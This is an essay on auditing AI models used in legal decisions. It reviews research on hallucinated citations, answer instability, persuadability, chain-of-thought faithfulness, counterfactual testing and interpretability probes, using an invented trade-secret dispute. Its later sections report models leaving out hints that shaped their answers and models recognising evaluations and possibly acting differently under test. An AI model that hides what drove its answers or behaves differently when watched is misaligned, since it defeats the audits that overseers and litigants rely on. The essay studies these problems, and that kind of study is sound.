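Unsupported claims are harder to spot than invented cases because the source exists. Liu and colleagues distinguish three forms: a lawyer may cite the right case but the wrong page, quote words that the opinion does not contain, or attribute a rule to a case that does not contain it. In Jakes v. Youngblood, for example, an attorney cited a Pennsylvania decision for the rule that a plaintiff must show the exact content of a defamatory statement, but the decision does not discuss the matter.

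As of October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority cited for a claim it did not support, according to Demir. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering are supposed to prevent both kinds of error. In the best-known test, published in 2025 by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, such tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The test covered earlier versions of the products, so its figures are not error rates for 2026. But the tools can still mislead people who don't check the answers. Demir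 reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Demir's own experiment tested whether newer models detect when the right authority is missing. It used the 5,314 test passages of CaseHOLD, a larger dataset drawn from US court opinions. In each passage, a court cites an earlier case and states its holding, the legal conclusion the case stands for. The holding is hidden, and the model must pick it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the correct candidate with a similar holding from another case.

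On the original test, the best generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the correct holding 88.2% of the time. When the correct holding was missing, it still picked a wrong one in 37.8% of passages. The other five generative models did so more often, up to 85.6% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of passages. But it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the passages that did have a correct holding, compared with under 8% for every generative model.

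These were mostly small, cheap models, and Demir had them reason as little as possible and answer with a single letter. A stronger model that was allowed to reason longer might do better, but Demir cites a study of twenty datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at declining to answer.

The error in the pump draft resembles these wrong choices because the model used the closest substitute for evidence that was missing from the file.

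### Misread statutes and overruled precedents

A draft can quote a case accurately and still misstate the law if a later court has overruled the case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise this from the overruling decision itself. They collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Each model received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and answered three questions.

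| Model | Which cases did this decision overrule? | Did the later case overrule the earlier one? | Did the earlier case overrule the later one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (235B) | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of correct answers. In some wrong answers to the first question, the model named one overruled case but missed another. In others, it named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule, or one that did not appear in the opinion.

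The models made different kinds of mistakes on the second question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, while GPT-5 did so 3 times but wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. A lawyer who reads "unknown" knows to check, but a wrong "no" could lead the lawyer to cite an overruled case in a brief.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow rules of thumb. The third question supports this to some extent, because a model can answer it from the two dates without reading the opinion. But scores of 1% or 2% on questions whose answers are stated in the text may also reflect trouble with very long documents, which is a different weakness from misunderstanding law. GPT-5 also did much better on newer decisions, correctly naming the overruled cases for 82% of pairs from 1954 onwards but only 35% of pairs from before 1882, though there were just 17 pairs in the earlier group.

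Much of the evidence on statutes comes from exams. In an older multiple-choice test that Posner and Saran summarise, the best GPT model correctly answered about 70% of questions on the US tax code and about 90% of those on Treasury regulations. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, built from 340 exams at the University of Zurich, where much of the law comes from written codes. Of its 7,537 questions, 2,841 require a written answer. Three language models marked the written answers against professors' reference answers, and each answer received the lowest of the three marks. The marking instructions penalised invented or incorrect citations of statutes. GPT-5 scored highest of the 35 models tested on the written questions, with 70.2.

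That score doesn't distinguish between misreading a statute, missing an issue, and reasoning badly. Fan and colleagues also could not obtain the students' own marks for comparison. *BLT* (2023), an early test of whether models could handle basic legal text, warns that even a perfect score would not mean that a model can handle legal matters, and that warning applies here too.

### Answers that change

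A model can also give different answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had disagreed, changed the names, and summarised the facts and each side's best arguments. They asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, set to zero.

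Researchers called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. This is a strict standard, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had only one or two stray answers. The researchers also tested o1, an early reasoning model whose temperature they could not lower, on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14.

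A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. This instability is more troubling for a litigant than an obvious blunder, because the losing party would receive competent reasons for a decision that could have gone the other way, also with competent reasons, if the model had run again.

This variation also complicates looking inside the model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect that it comes from tiny rounding differences, which arise when computers add the same numbers in a different order or when a company spreads requests over different machines. An auditor who reran the pump file to record the activations might therefore get a different recommendation, and the recorded activations would not be the ones that produced the original draft.

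Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, and this is easier to exploit. The issue reached the courts through disputes over "ordinary meaning", meaning how ordinary speakers would understand a term in a statute or contract. In a concurring opinion in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co., US appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He argued that models could help because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

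In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes. They worded the question in nine ways. One version asked whether the loss was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Others asked whether it was not covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only 9 produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

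GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was more consistent than this result suggests. It gave the same judgment under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, would confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only a third of the time. A party could therefore keep rewording the question until it got the answer it wanted.

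The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. At best, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, using a cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" that the researchers had set from the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have scored 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through her floor. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people did.

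Most of these models were small and had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument depends on the amount of text that models learn from. Their findings weaken that argument but are little evidence of how consistent the models of 2026 are.

Even a model that answers consistently can fail. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes cases in which a term has several legitimate meanings and a model presents one of them as the answer. The model could choose the same meaning every time, and the parties would never learn that another reading was available.

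### Undue sway by advocates

A model, like a judge, should be open to good arguments, but it fails when it is so persuadable that the better advocate wins regardless of the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) presents an experiment designed to measure this in disputes where nobody can say for certain which side is right.

The study used 15 split appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Language models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and other models acted as judges. Each judge saw the same facts with arguments from different pairs of advocates. In the pump case, the manufacturer would have the stronger advocate in one run and the rival would have it in the next. If the model recommended the side with the stronger advocate both times, it would be responding to the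 advocacy, since the file had not changed.

Suttle and Lillis also varied the order of the arguments, separated legal content from rhetorical style, and compared the models' reactions with human experts' ratings of the same arguments. These comparisons are needed because a model may be judging well if it favors the argument experts consider legally stronger, but not if it is swayed by confident phrasing or by whichever side it reads last.

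The countries were chosen partly because models seem to know more about US law than about the law of smaller English-speaking countries, so in an Irish case they may have less to rely on besides what the advocates tell them. Fifteen disputes is a small sample for testing such differences. Suttle and Lillis also review earlier research outside law, which found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. Such resistance would reduce undue influence on a model acting as judge, but it could also lead the model to ignore good arguments.

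### Different treatment of like parties

There is little direct evidence on whether models treat similar litigants differently in legal tasks. In the closest experiment, Posner and Saran repeated other researchers' study of 31 US federal judges, with GPT-4o in the judges' place. The judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case based on a real one. Half read a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half read one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. These differences were legally irrelevant.

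The human judges tended to rule for the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o instead followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in another version of the study. Posner and Saran tried many other models and got largely the same result.

This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not test for discrimination. The defendant's name, nationality and behaviour all changed together, so a bias for one nationality could have offset a reaction to the behaviour. The experiment also used a single case with a precedent directly on point, which leaves less room for bias than an evenly balanced dispute. A direct test would change only the name, race, gender or wealth of a party across many files and compare the recommendations. The finding about sympathy does not show whether a tribunal's model would favour a famous company over a small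 manufacturer.

### What has improved with stronger models

Invented citations have declined most clearly. They made up about a quarter of the citations in GPT-3.5's documents but only a few per cent in later models, although the rate rose again with GPT-5.1. Unsupported claims have been more persistent. They make up a large share of the recorded incidents, and even the best generative model in Demir's test chose a wrong holding in more than a third of the altered passages. When asked to name overruled cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did far better than the other 2025 models but still failed more than a quarter of the time.

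Progress on contested cases is harder to judge because a model may remember how the court ruled. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme disguised their cases, and the three models agreed with the real outcome only 46% to 54% of the time. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten newer models the facts and the central question of 110 US Supreme Court cases in which the justices had disagreed. The models sided with the Court 91% of the time on average, from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5.

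Some of that gap may be real improvement, but the models could have read about many of the outcomes during training, because the cases dated from 2005 to 2025 and the facts came from a public website about the Court. The averages barely moved over three runs, but this does not establish that newer models are more stable, because individual answers can change while the average stays the same. Demir checked for memorisation in the citation test by hiding case names and references, and found that the models knew much of the case law but did not depend on that knowledge.

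## What can be explained without opening the model

The argument's second premise is that methods that don't examine a model's internals cannot fully show what caused an output. An auditor without access to the activations can still read the reasoning the model writes, change a fact in the case file and compare the answers, and check the records of what people gave the model and what they did with its draft. These methods are much cheaper than a white-box audit. If they were enough for every dispute in which the cause matters, there would be little reason to examine the model's features.

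### The reasoning a model writes

Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Not all products show it to the user. In the pump case, the tribunal could ask the vendor for this text and look for the step where "could have" turned into "did".

Reading the model's chain of thought would reveal the cause of the draft only if the text is faithful to what produced it. A reader can directly judge whether the text is plausible, but that doesn't establish that it is faithful. A chain of thought that read "the claimant is a small firm, so recommend dismissal" might be faithful, though no tribunal would accept it as a reason. Conversely, the model might write a plausible discussion of reverse engineering that had no effect on its recommendation.

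Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four requirements. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on hidden factors. The text must include every important cause of the conclusion. The reasoning should also be sound by the standards of the field, although they acknowledge that a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately.

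Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as an answer suggested by a professor. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so complete reasoning would mention the hint. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

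Newer results vary more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, in 41,832 runs on 498 academic questions. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time, the highest. The models were least likely to mention a hint about an answer they had supposedly given earlier. Three automatic methods of judging acknowledgment gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so the exact figures depend on the method.

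People who see only the final answer learn much less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the model's reasoning and its visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
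| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

This is a crude measure. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and the reasoning has more chances to contain them because it is usually much longer than the answer. Some of the models might also have made the same mistake without a hint. Still, these words appeared in 93% of the reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its 819 visible answers, and better measurement seems unlikely to remove a gap that large.

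Suppose a clerk typed "this claim looks weak to me" into the tribunal's instructions to the model. The remark could change the model's recommendation without appearing in the memo that the parties receive. The parties would be more likely to find it in the chain of thought, which is a good reason to ask for that text even though it is incomplete.

Barez and colleagues discuss several defences of written reasoning. On hard tasks, a model may need the intermediate steps to reach an answer, so the text is part of the computation rather than a later justification. Working through a long legal file could be such a task. Even an incomplete chain of thought can alert a monitor to misconduct. They also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They conclude that written reasoning can help explain an output once someone has checked the reasoning by other means,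 but should not serve as the explanation on its own. In a sample of 1,000 papers about chain of thought, they found that 217 relied on it as a true account of the model's computation, including 3 of the 13 on law and finance.

This may ask more of models than of judges, who also rationalise. Barez and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that courts can test people's accounts against documents and through cross-examination, that training can push a model to hide its aims, and that inspecting activations raises none of the moral objections to inspecting a person's thoughts. Their argument is weaker for a draft that a judge has adopted, because the Morgan rule still protects the judge's thinking from inquiry.

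### Checking a memo on its merits

A stronger defence is that a lawyer can check a legal memo without knowing where it came from. The lawyer can look up each authority, compare each statement of fact with the file, and follow the argument that connects them. Supervisors have long checked trainees' work this way. This kind of check catches the error in the pump draft in a few minutes.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. A model might copy a correct diagnosis from comparable cases in its training data and then explain it with textbook knowledge. The explanation would be unfaithful, but a doctor could still use it to verify the diagnosis. The researchers warn that such explanations can also make doctors trust a system too much and hide systematic errors.

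In law, checking the merits works best when there is a right answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert reviewed contradictory answers to the same legal question and found the analysis on both sides sound. A party who lost such a case could check every line of the memo and still not learn why the model had favoured the other side. The check can also miss omissions, since a memo may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the claimant's best argument. Finding the omission requires someone who knows the file, and a judge who has to reread the whole file saves little time by using the draft.

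Nor does a check on the merits reach a complaint that a forbidden ground tipped a close case.

### Asking the model what influenced it

The manufacturer might ask for something simpler: that someone put the question to the model. Did the claimant's size affect the recommendation? Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets out conditions that a machine's statement about itself would have to meet before it could count as evidence about the machine's internal states:

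- The statement stays the same when someone rewords the question, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer.
- "I" refers to the system that produced the statement, under all of those wordings.
- Either training did not install the statement as a stock reply, or an experiment shows that it depends on an internal state. The experimenters must identify that state by something other than the statement itself, then change it and see the statement change.

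Šekrst borrows the legal term "admissible" for statements that meet these conditions, but the conditions are philosophical, not a court's rules of evidence.

Šekrst's experiments concerned consciousness and used small models. A version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst also traced the wording of the denials. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection of general text similar to OLMo 2's initial training data, but about 2,664 times per billion in the selected dialogues later used to train the model to act as an assistant.

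"I relied only on the evidence in the file" could be a stock reply of the same kind. Every assistant now in use has had this later training, so Šekrst's standard would require an experiment on the model's internal state before anyone could accept such a sentence as evidence. Although this seems to support premise 2, the manufacturer does not have to rely on the sentence. Without opening the model, an auditor can test whether the claimant's size made a difference by checking whether the model gives the same recommendation for a larger claimant.

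### Changing one fact

A counterfactual test changes one thing in the input and compares the answers. Imagine an auditor who prepares 100 trade-secret files, each in two copies. In one copy the claimant is Brackley Pumps, an invented firm, and in the other it is a manufacturer that everyone has heard of. The copies are otherwise identical. The auditor runs all 200 through the tribunal's tool in random order, with the tribunal's usual instructions, and gets these invented results:

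| | Famous name: dismiss | Famous name: uphold |
|---|---|---|
| **Brackley: dismiss** | 50 | 18 |
| **Brackley: uphold** | 4 | 28 |

The model recommended dismissing 68 of Brackley's claims and 54 of the famous company's. Only the 22 pairs with different recommendations contribute to the gap:

$$\frac{18 - 4}{100} = 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the name had no effect, each of those 22 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur in about 0.4% of such tests. Since nothing else differed between the copies, this is good evidence that the name changed some of the recommendations. The auditor can reach this causal finding without examining the model's internals, and it addresses the question usually at issue in a discrimination claim.

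In 50 of the 68 files in which the model recommended dismissing Brackley's claim, it also recommended dismissing the famous company's, so the comparison does not show that a real company in Brackley's position lost its case because of its name. To find out, that company would have to run its own file many times under each name, because a model can change its answer between two runs of the same text.

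The auditor also can't tell from this test what about the name mattered. The model may have responded to the company's fame, its presumed size, or something in the training data about its inventions. Adding an invented multinational or a real but obscure firm to the test can help separate these explanations, but the auditor has to think of each one first.

Removing one thing at a time also misses some causes. If the auditor deletes the engineer's statement and the model still recommends dismissal, the statement may still have contributed to the original draft, because another passage could have been enough to produce the same recommendation without it.

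The number of runs also matters. Stewart's proposed right to 50 queries would allow only 25 pairs. At the rate in the example, five or six pairs would give different results. If there were five and all went against Brackley, chance alone would still produce a split that one-sided once in 16 tests. Fifty queries would be more useful for repeating a single claimant's file, with 25 runs under each name.

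### Models that recognise a test

A counterfactual test assumes that the model treats the auditor's files as it treats real ones. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure comes from alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour that a model's makers did not intend, so it does not show how often a model would recognise an invented trade-secret file.

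A model can also notice a test without changing its answer. Internal evidence could help show whether noticing affected the answer. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audits of the same model, and in 43% of the transcripts a judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this figure from Anthropic's report on the model and objects that the company did not say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

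For the pump tribunal, the most likely danger is that a model would treat both parties more evenly in tests than in real cases. A gap between the paired files would still be evidence of bias, but finding no gap would be less reassuring. The auditor could reduce this problem by changing the names in closed cases and sending them through the tribunal's ordinary workflow.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

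A vendor might prefer to run the tests itself and send the claimant an explanation such as "the recommendation would have changed if you had filed a signed confidentiality agreement". This could be true but misleading, because changing the claimant's name might also have changed the recommendation, and the vendor has no reason to mention that.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show how much choice a vendor would have over which explanation to give. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation may lose if it reveals too much. In a standard credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. A vendor could also choose the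 method of explanation, and four common methods ranked the influence of a person's characteristics differently when explaining the same prediction.

Bordt and colleagues argue that nothing in the model determines which of these explanations is true, so an outsider has no principled reason to reject the one the company prefers. An examiner must be able to query the system even to check whether an explanation fits it. An examiner with that access should ignore the company's explanation and test directly for the behaviour that matters, such as a different result for small firms.

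The experiments used tables of personal data, not language models. But a case file contains far more than 20 facts that could be varied, so a legal vendor would probably have a wider choice of explanations. The objection also applies to feature-level explanations if the vendor decides which features to report.

### Records of sources, prompts and edits

Records can sometimes show what caused a false finding without any experiment. In the pump case, the tribunal's log of instructions, documents and edits might show that the search tool had supplied only half of the engineer's statement. Or it might show that a clerk had asked for "a recommendation to dismiss, since the rival reverse-engineered the pump". The false finding would then have come from the clerk, and searching the model's features for it would waste money.

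Litigants have used records to prove hidden causes, as the defence did with the prosecution's notes in Foster v. Chatman. Checking records is also the only one of these methods that can show what the judge did, such as signing the ruling without opening the file.

A log shows what went into the model and what came out, but not which parts of the input affected the output. To find out, the auditor has to change part of the input and run the model again, which is possible only if the tribunal kept the exact instructions and the vendor still offers the same version of the model. The parties may also be unable to see the log, for the same reason they may not see the draft.

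### The cheapest check for each failure

Barez and colleagues identify one kind of unfaithful reasoning that they think only a white-box method can detect. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation as it added 36 and 59 found that it partly used features that worked like a table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. The answer was correct, so nothing in the output revealed the shortcut.

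A legal shortcut of this kind would matter mainly if it sometimes led to the wrong recommendation. The mistake would then be visible in the model's output on some files, and the difficulty would be finding those files. An auditor who saw that a feature for the commercial setting had affected the pump draft would know to vary the setting, which might not otherwise have occurred to anyone. Premise 2 is therefore too strong for most of the failures below. Internal evidence could still help with some of them, mostly by explaining why an error recurs or revealing a cause that nobody had thought to test.

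| Failure | Cheapest check that catches it | What only internal evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | Look up the citation | Nothing the parties need |
| Unsupported claim | Compare the sentence with its source | Whether the model's activations separate "could have" from "did" |
| Misread law | Read the statute, and check whether a later court overruled the case | Whether the activations register that the case has lost its authority |
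| Unstable answer | Run the same file several times | Nothing the parties need |
| Undue sway | Give each side the stronger advocate in turn | Which quality of the argument had the effect, if rewriting it cannot separate them |
| Unequal treatment | Run paired files that differ in one trait | A trait that nobody thought to vary, or signs that the model recognised the test |
| Slanted instructions | Read the log, remove the remark and run the file again | Nothing the parties need |
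| Draft adopted unread | Check who opened and edited which documents | Nothing, since the relevant cause is the judge's conduct |

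## Whether models contain features that match legal concepts

Internal evidence could explain why the pump draft changed "could have" to "did" only if something inside the model corresponds to the legal distinction between the two. Premise 3 is that models contain features that match legal concepts. To test this premise, researchers need a list of concepts that lawyers drew up without looking at any model, and trade-secret law has one.

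### The CATO catalogue

Lawyers who argue from precedent compare the facts of a new dispute with those of decided cases. Researchers in AI and law have long tried to write down which facts matter. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO represented them as dimensions along which a trade-secret case can favour one side or the other. Vincent Aleven's CATO (1997), a system for teaching case-based argument, used 26 factors instead, numbered F1 to F27 with F9 unused.

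| Helps the claimant | Helps the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2: defendant paid the claimant's employee to defect with information | F1: claimant disclosed the information in negotiations |
| F4: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F3: defendant's employee alone developed the claimant's product |
| F6: claimant took security measures | F5: the agreement did not specify what was confidential |
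| F7: a former employee brought development materials along | F10: claimant disclosed the information to outsiders |
| F8: access to the information saved the defendant time or money | F11: the information concerns customers and suppliers |
| F12: disclosures to outsiders carried restrictions | F16: someone could learn the information by reverse engineering |
| F13: the parties had a non-competition agreement | F17: defendant developed its product independently |
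| F14: defendant used restricted materials | F19: claimant took no security measures |
| F15: nobody else made the product | F20: competitors knew the information |
| F18: the products are identical | F23: claimant waived confidentiality |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | F24: public sources contained the information |
| F22: defendant used invasive techniques | F25: defendant did reverse-engineer the information |
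| F26: defendant used deception | F27: claimant disclosed the information in a public forum |

A factor is an intermediate step between the raw facts and the legal conclusion. For example, the fact that a company kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls establishes F19, which supports the conclusion that the information was not a trade secret. A factor helps one side without deciding the case, so a court may find both F6 and F16 and have to weigh them.

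### The passages and the models

Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 factors in the activations of three small open models. Real judgments usually mix several factors, so the researchers used generated passages of two to four sentences. Tencent's model Hy3 wrote most of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled each one against all 26 definitions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements. The researchers kept a passage only if the labels confirmed its intended factor and any other factor followed logically from it. This left 6,992 passages with a factor, 217 to 324 per factor, and 901 with none. The passages vary in industry, type of information and style. F19, for example, appears in both a story about a biotech supplier and a mock legal complaint.

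A human audit then covered 220 passages, eight for each factor and twelve with no factor, with the models' labels hidden. The human and machine labels agreed on 217 (98.6%). This is good evidence that the labels are accurate on short, clean passages. The audit doesn't measure how often lawyers would disagree, which Zhang and Ashley say would require a study with several experts.

The three models were the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. The researchers recorded activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model's layers, and averaged them over the tokens in each passage. They fitted their classifiers on about half the passages and tested them on the rest.

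For each factor, they trained a linear probe on the full activations, then tried to detect the same factor with very few SAE features. They used published SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features per layer. On the fitting half of the data, they ranked every feature by how well its strength alone separated passages with the factor from passages without it. They then fitted a new classifier to the best feature or the best five. For comparison, they drew five features at random, twenty times.

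### What the readouts scored

The scores are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) defines AUC as the likelihood that a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one. Suppose a readout for F25 gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two passages that contain the factor, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that don't. It ranks five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

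| Classifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

These are averages over the 26 factors at each model's middle layer. The probes on full activations did better still, scoring 0.998 or more for every factor at its best layer. Single features varied more, with best-layer scores from 0.861 for F14 (restricted materials) in Qwen3-1.7B to 1.000 for F26 (deception) in Qwen3-8B. Using five features raised the F14 score to 0.970. Zhang and Ashley chose the best layer on the test passages themselves, which inflates the best-layer scores, but probably only slightly, since the next-best layer typically scored just 0.011 lower.

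The random baseline is a bigger problem. The random features included inactive ones, and nobody searched them for good predictors, whereas the selected features were the best of tens of thousands. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with some components fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values, then searched those SAEs for useful features too. On a standard test of how well individual features match concepts such as sentiment, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. The experiments included Gemma-2 2B, one of the models in the legal study. Searching a large enough collection can therefore turn up a good predictor even when training did little to shape the features.

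SAE features also have no clear advantage in accuracy over simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tried them on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent gain, even when examples were scarce or one class was rare. An ordinary probe often did better when the test passages differed in kind from the training passages, for instance because they were in another language. But using five features does give a person a short list to inspect, because the score breaks down into five contributions.

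Zhang and Ashley checked whether that short list depends on the sample. For Qwen3-8B, they redrew the fitting passages three times, selected five features each time, and divided the number of features two lists shared by the number appearing in either. Two lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43. The average score reached the threshold of 0.6, set in advance, for 22 of the 26 factors. For each of the other four, ten more rounds selected only eight or nine different features in total, and the predictions stayed accurate. The lists are therefore fairly stable, but this check used the same SAE throughout, and two auditors might use different ones.

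### One feature for two factors

In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 at layer 7 is the best single feature for both F16 and F25. If the tribunal's tool ran on this model, an auditor might find this feature active on the engineer's statement. That would confirm that the statement is about reverse engineering, which is already clear from the text. It would not show whether the model represented the reverse engineering as possible or as having happened, and the pump case depends on that distinction.

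High AUCs can hide this sort of confusion. An average factor has about 135 of the 3,961 test passages, so the F25 readout had to rank its passages above roughly 3,826 others, of which F16 passages made up about 3.5%. Imagine a readout that ranked F25 above everything else perfectly but did no better than a coin toss between F25 and F16. Its AUC would be

$$0.965 \times 1 + 0.035 \times 0.5 \approx 0.98$$

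The actual readout from feature 20148 scored 0.951 on F25, so it may not distinguish the two factors. The F16 score is even less informative on this question because Zhang and Ashley excluded from the comparison any passage whose factor implies F16. F25 presumably does, since a defendant who learned the method by dismantling a pump has shown that it can be learned that way.

The same calculation gives a better result for the full activations. The probe's AUC is 0.998, so even if every ranking error involved an F16 passage, it would still rank F25 above F16 about 94% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B's activations therefore seem to contain something that separates the two kinds of passage, even if feature 20148 does not capture it. An auditor who looked only at the best feature could wrongly conclude that the model does not distinguish the two factors.

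In both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, F16 and F25 have different best features, but some other factors share one. F24 and F27 have the same best feature in both models, although F24 is about whether public sources contained the information and F27 is about whether the claimant disclosed it in public.

### The concept or its usual wording

Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier without using a language model. Its only inputs were the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage, with more weight on the rarer ones, and its AUC was also near-perfect. Such a classifier has no representation of who did what to whom. If words alone are enough to sort the passages, a probe could succeed by reading those words back out of the activations, and Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their experiment cannot show whether it did. The objection applies to the single features as well, since a feature for the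 phrase "reverse engineering" would do well on passages that one model generated on request.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs passages in which the words and the legal fact come apart. These are invented ones for the pump case:

| Passage | Does F25 apply? |
|---|---|
| The rival's engineers bought a pump, took it apart and worked out the calibration method. | Yes |
| A customer bought a pump, took it apart and worked out the calibration method, but never told the rival. | No |
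| The rival's engineers proposed reverse-engineering a pump, but the company never obtained one. | No |
| With the casing off, the rival's staff measured each part until their own pump gave the same readings. | Yes |

A readout that tracks F25 should score the first and last passages highest. One that tracks wording would probably score the second and third above the last, which contains none of the usual phrases. Zhang and Ashley propose similar tests as future work, such as using a passage in which someone other than the claimant takes the security measures.

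Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this control in another field in *Structured but Silent*. They trained probes to predict whether a user's request calls for outside information, a calculation, or an action such as a booking. They also wrote 220 misleading requests. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists, which sounds like a query about live inventory but contains its own answer. On these requests, the probes for all four models tested beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. This suggests that the probes relied on something besides vocabulary.

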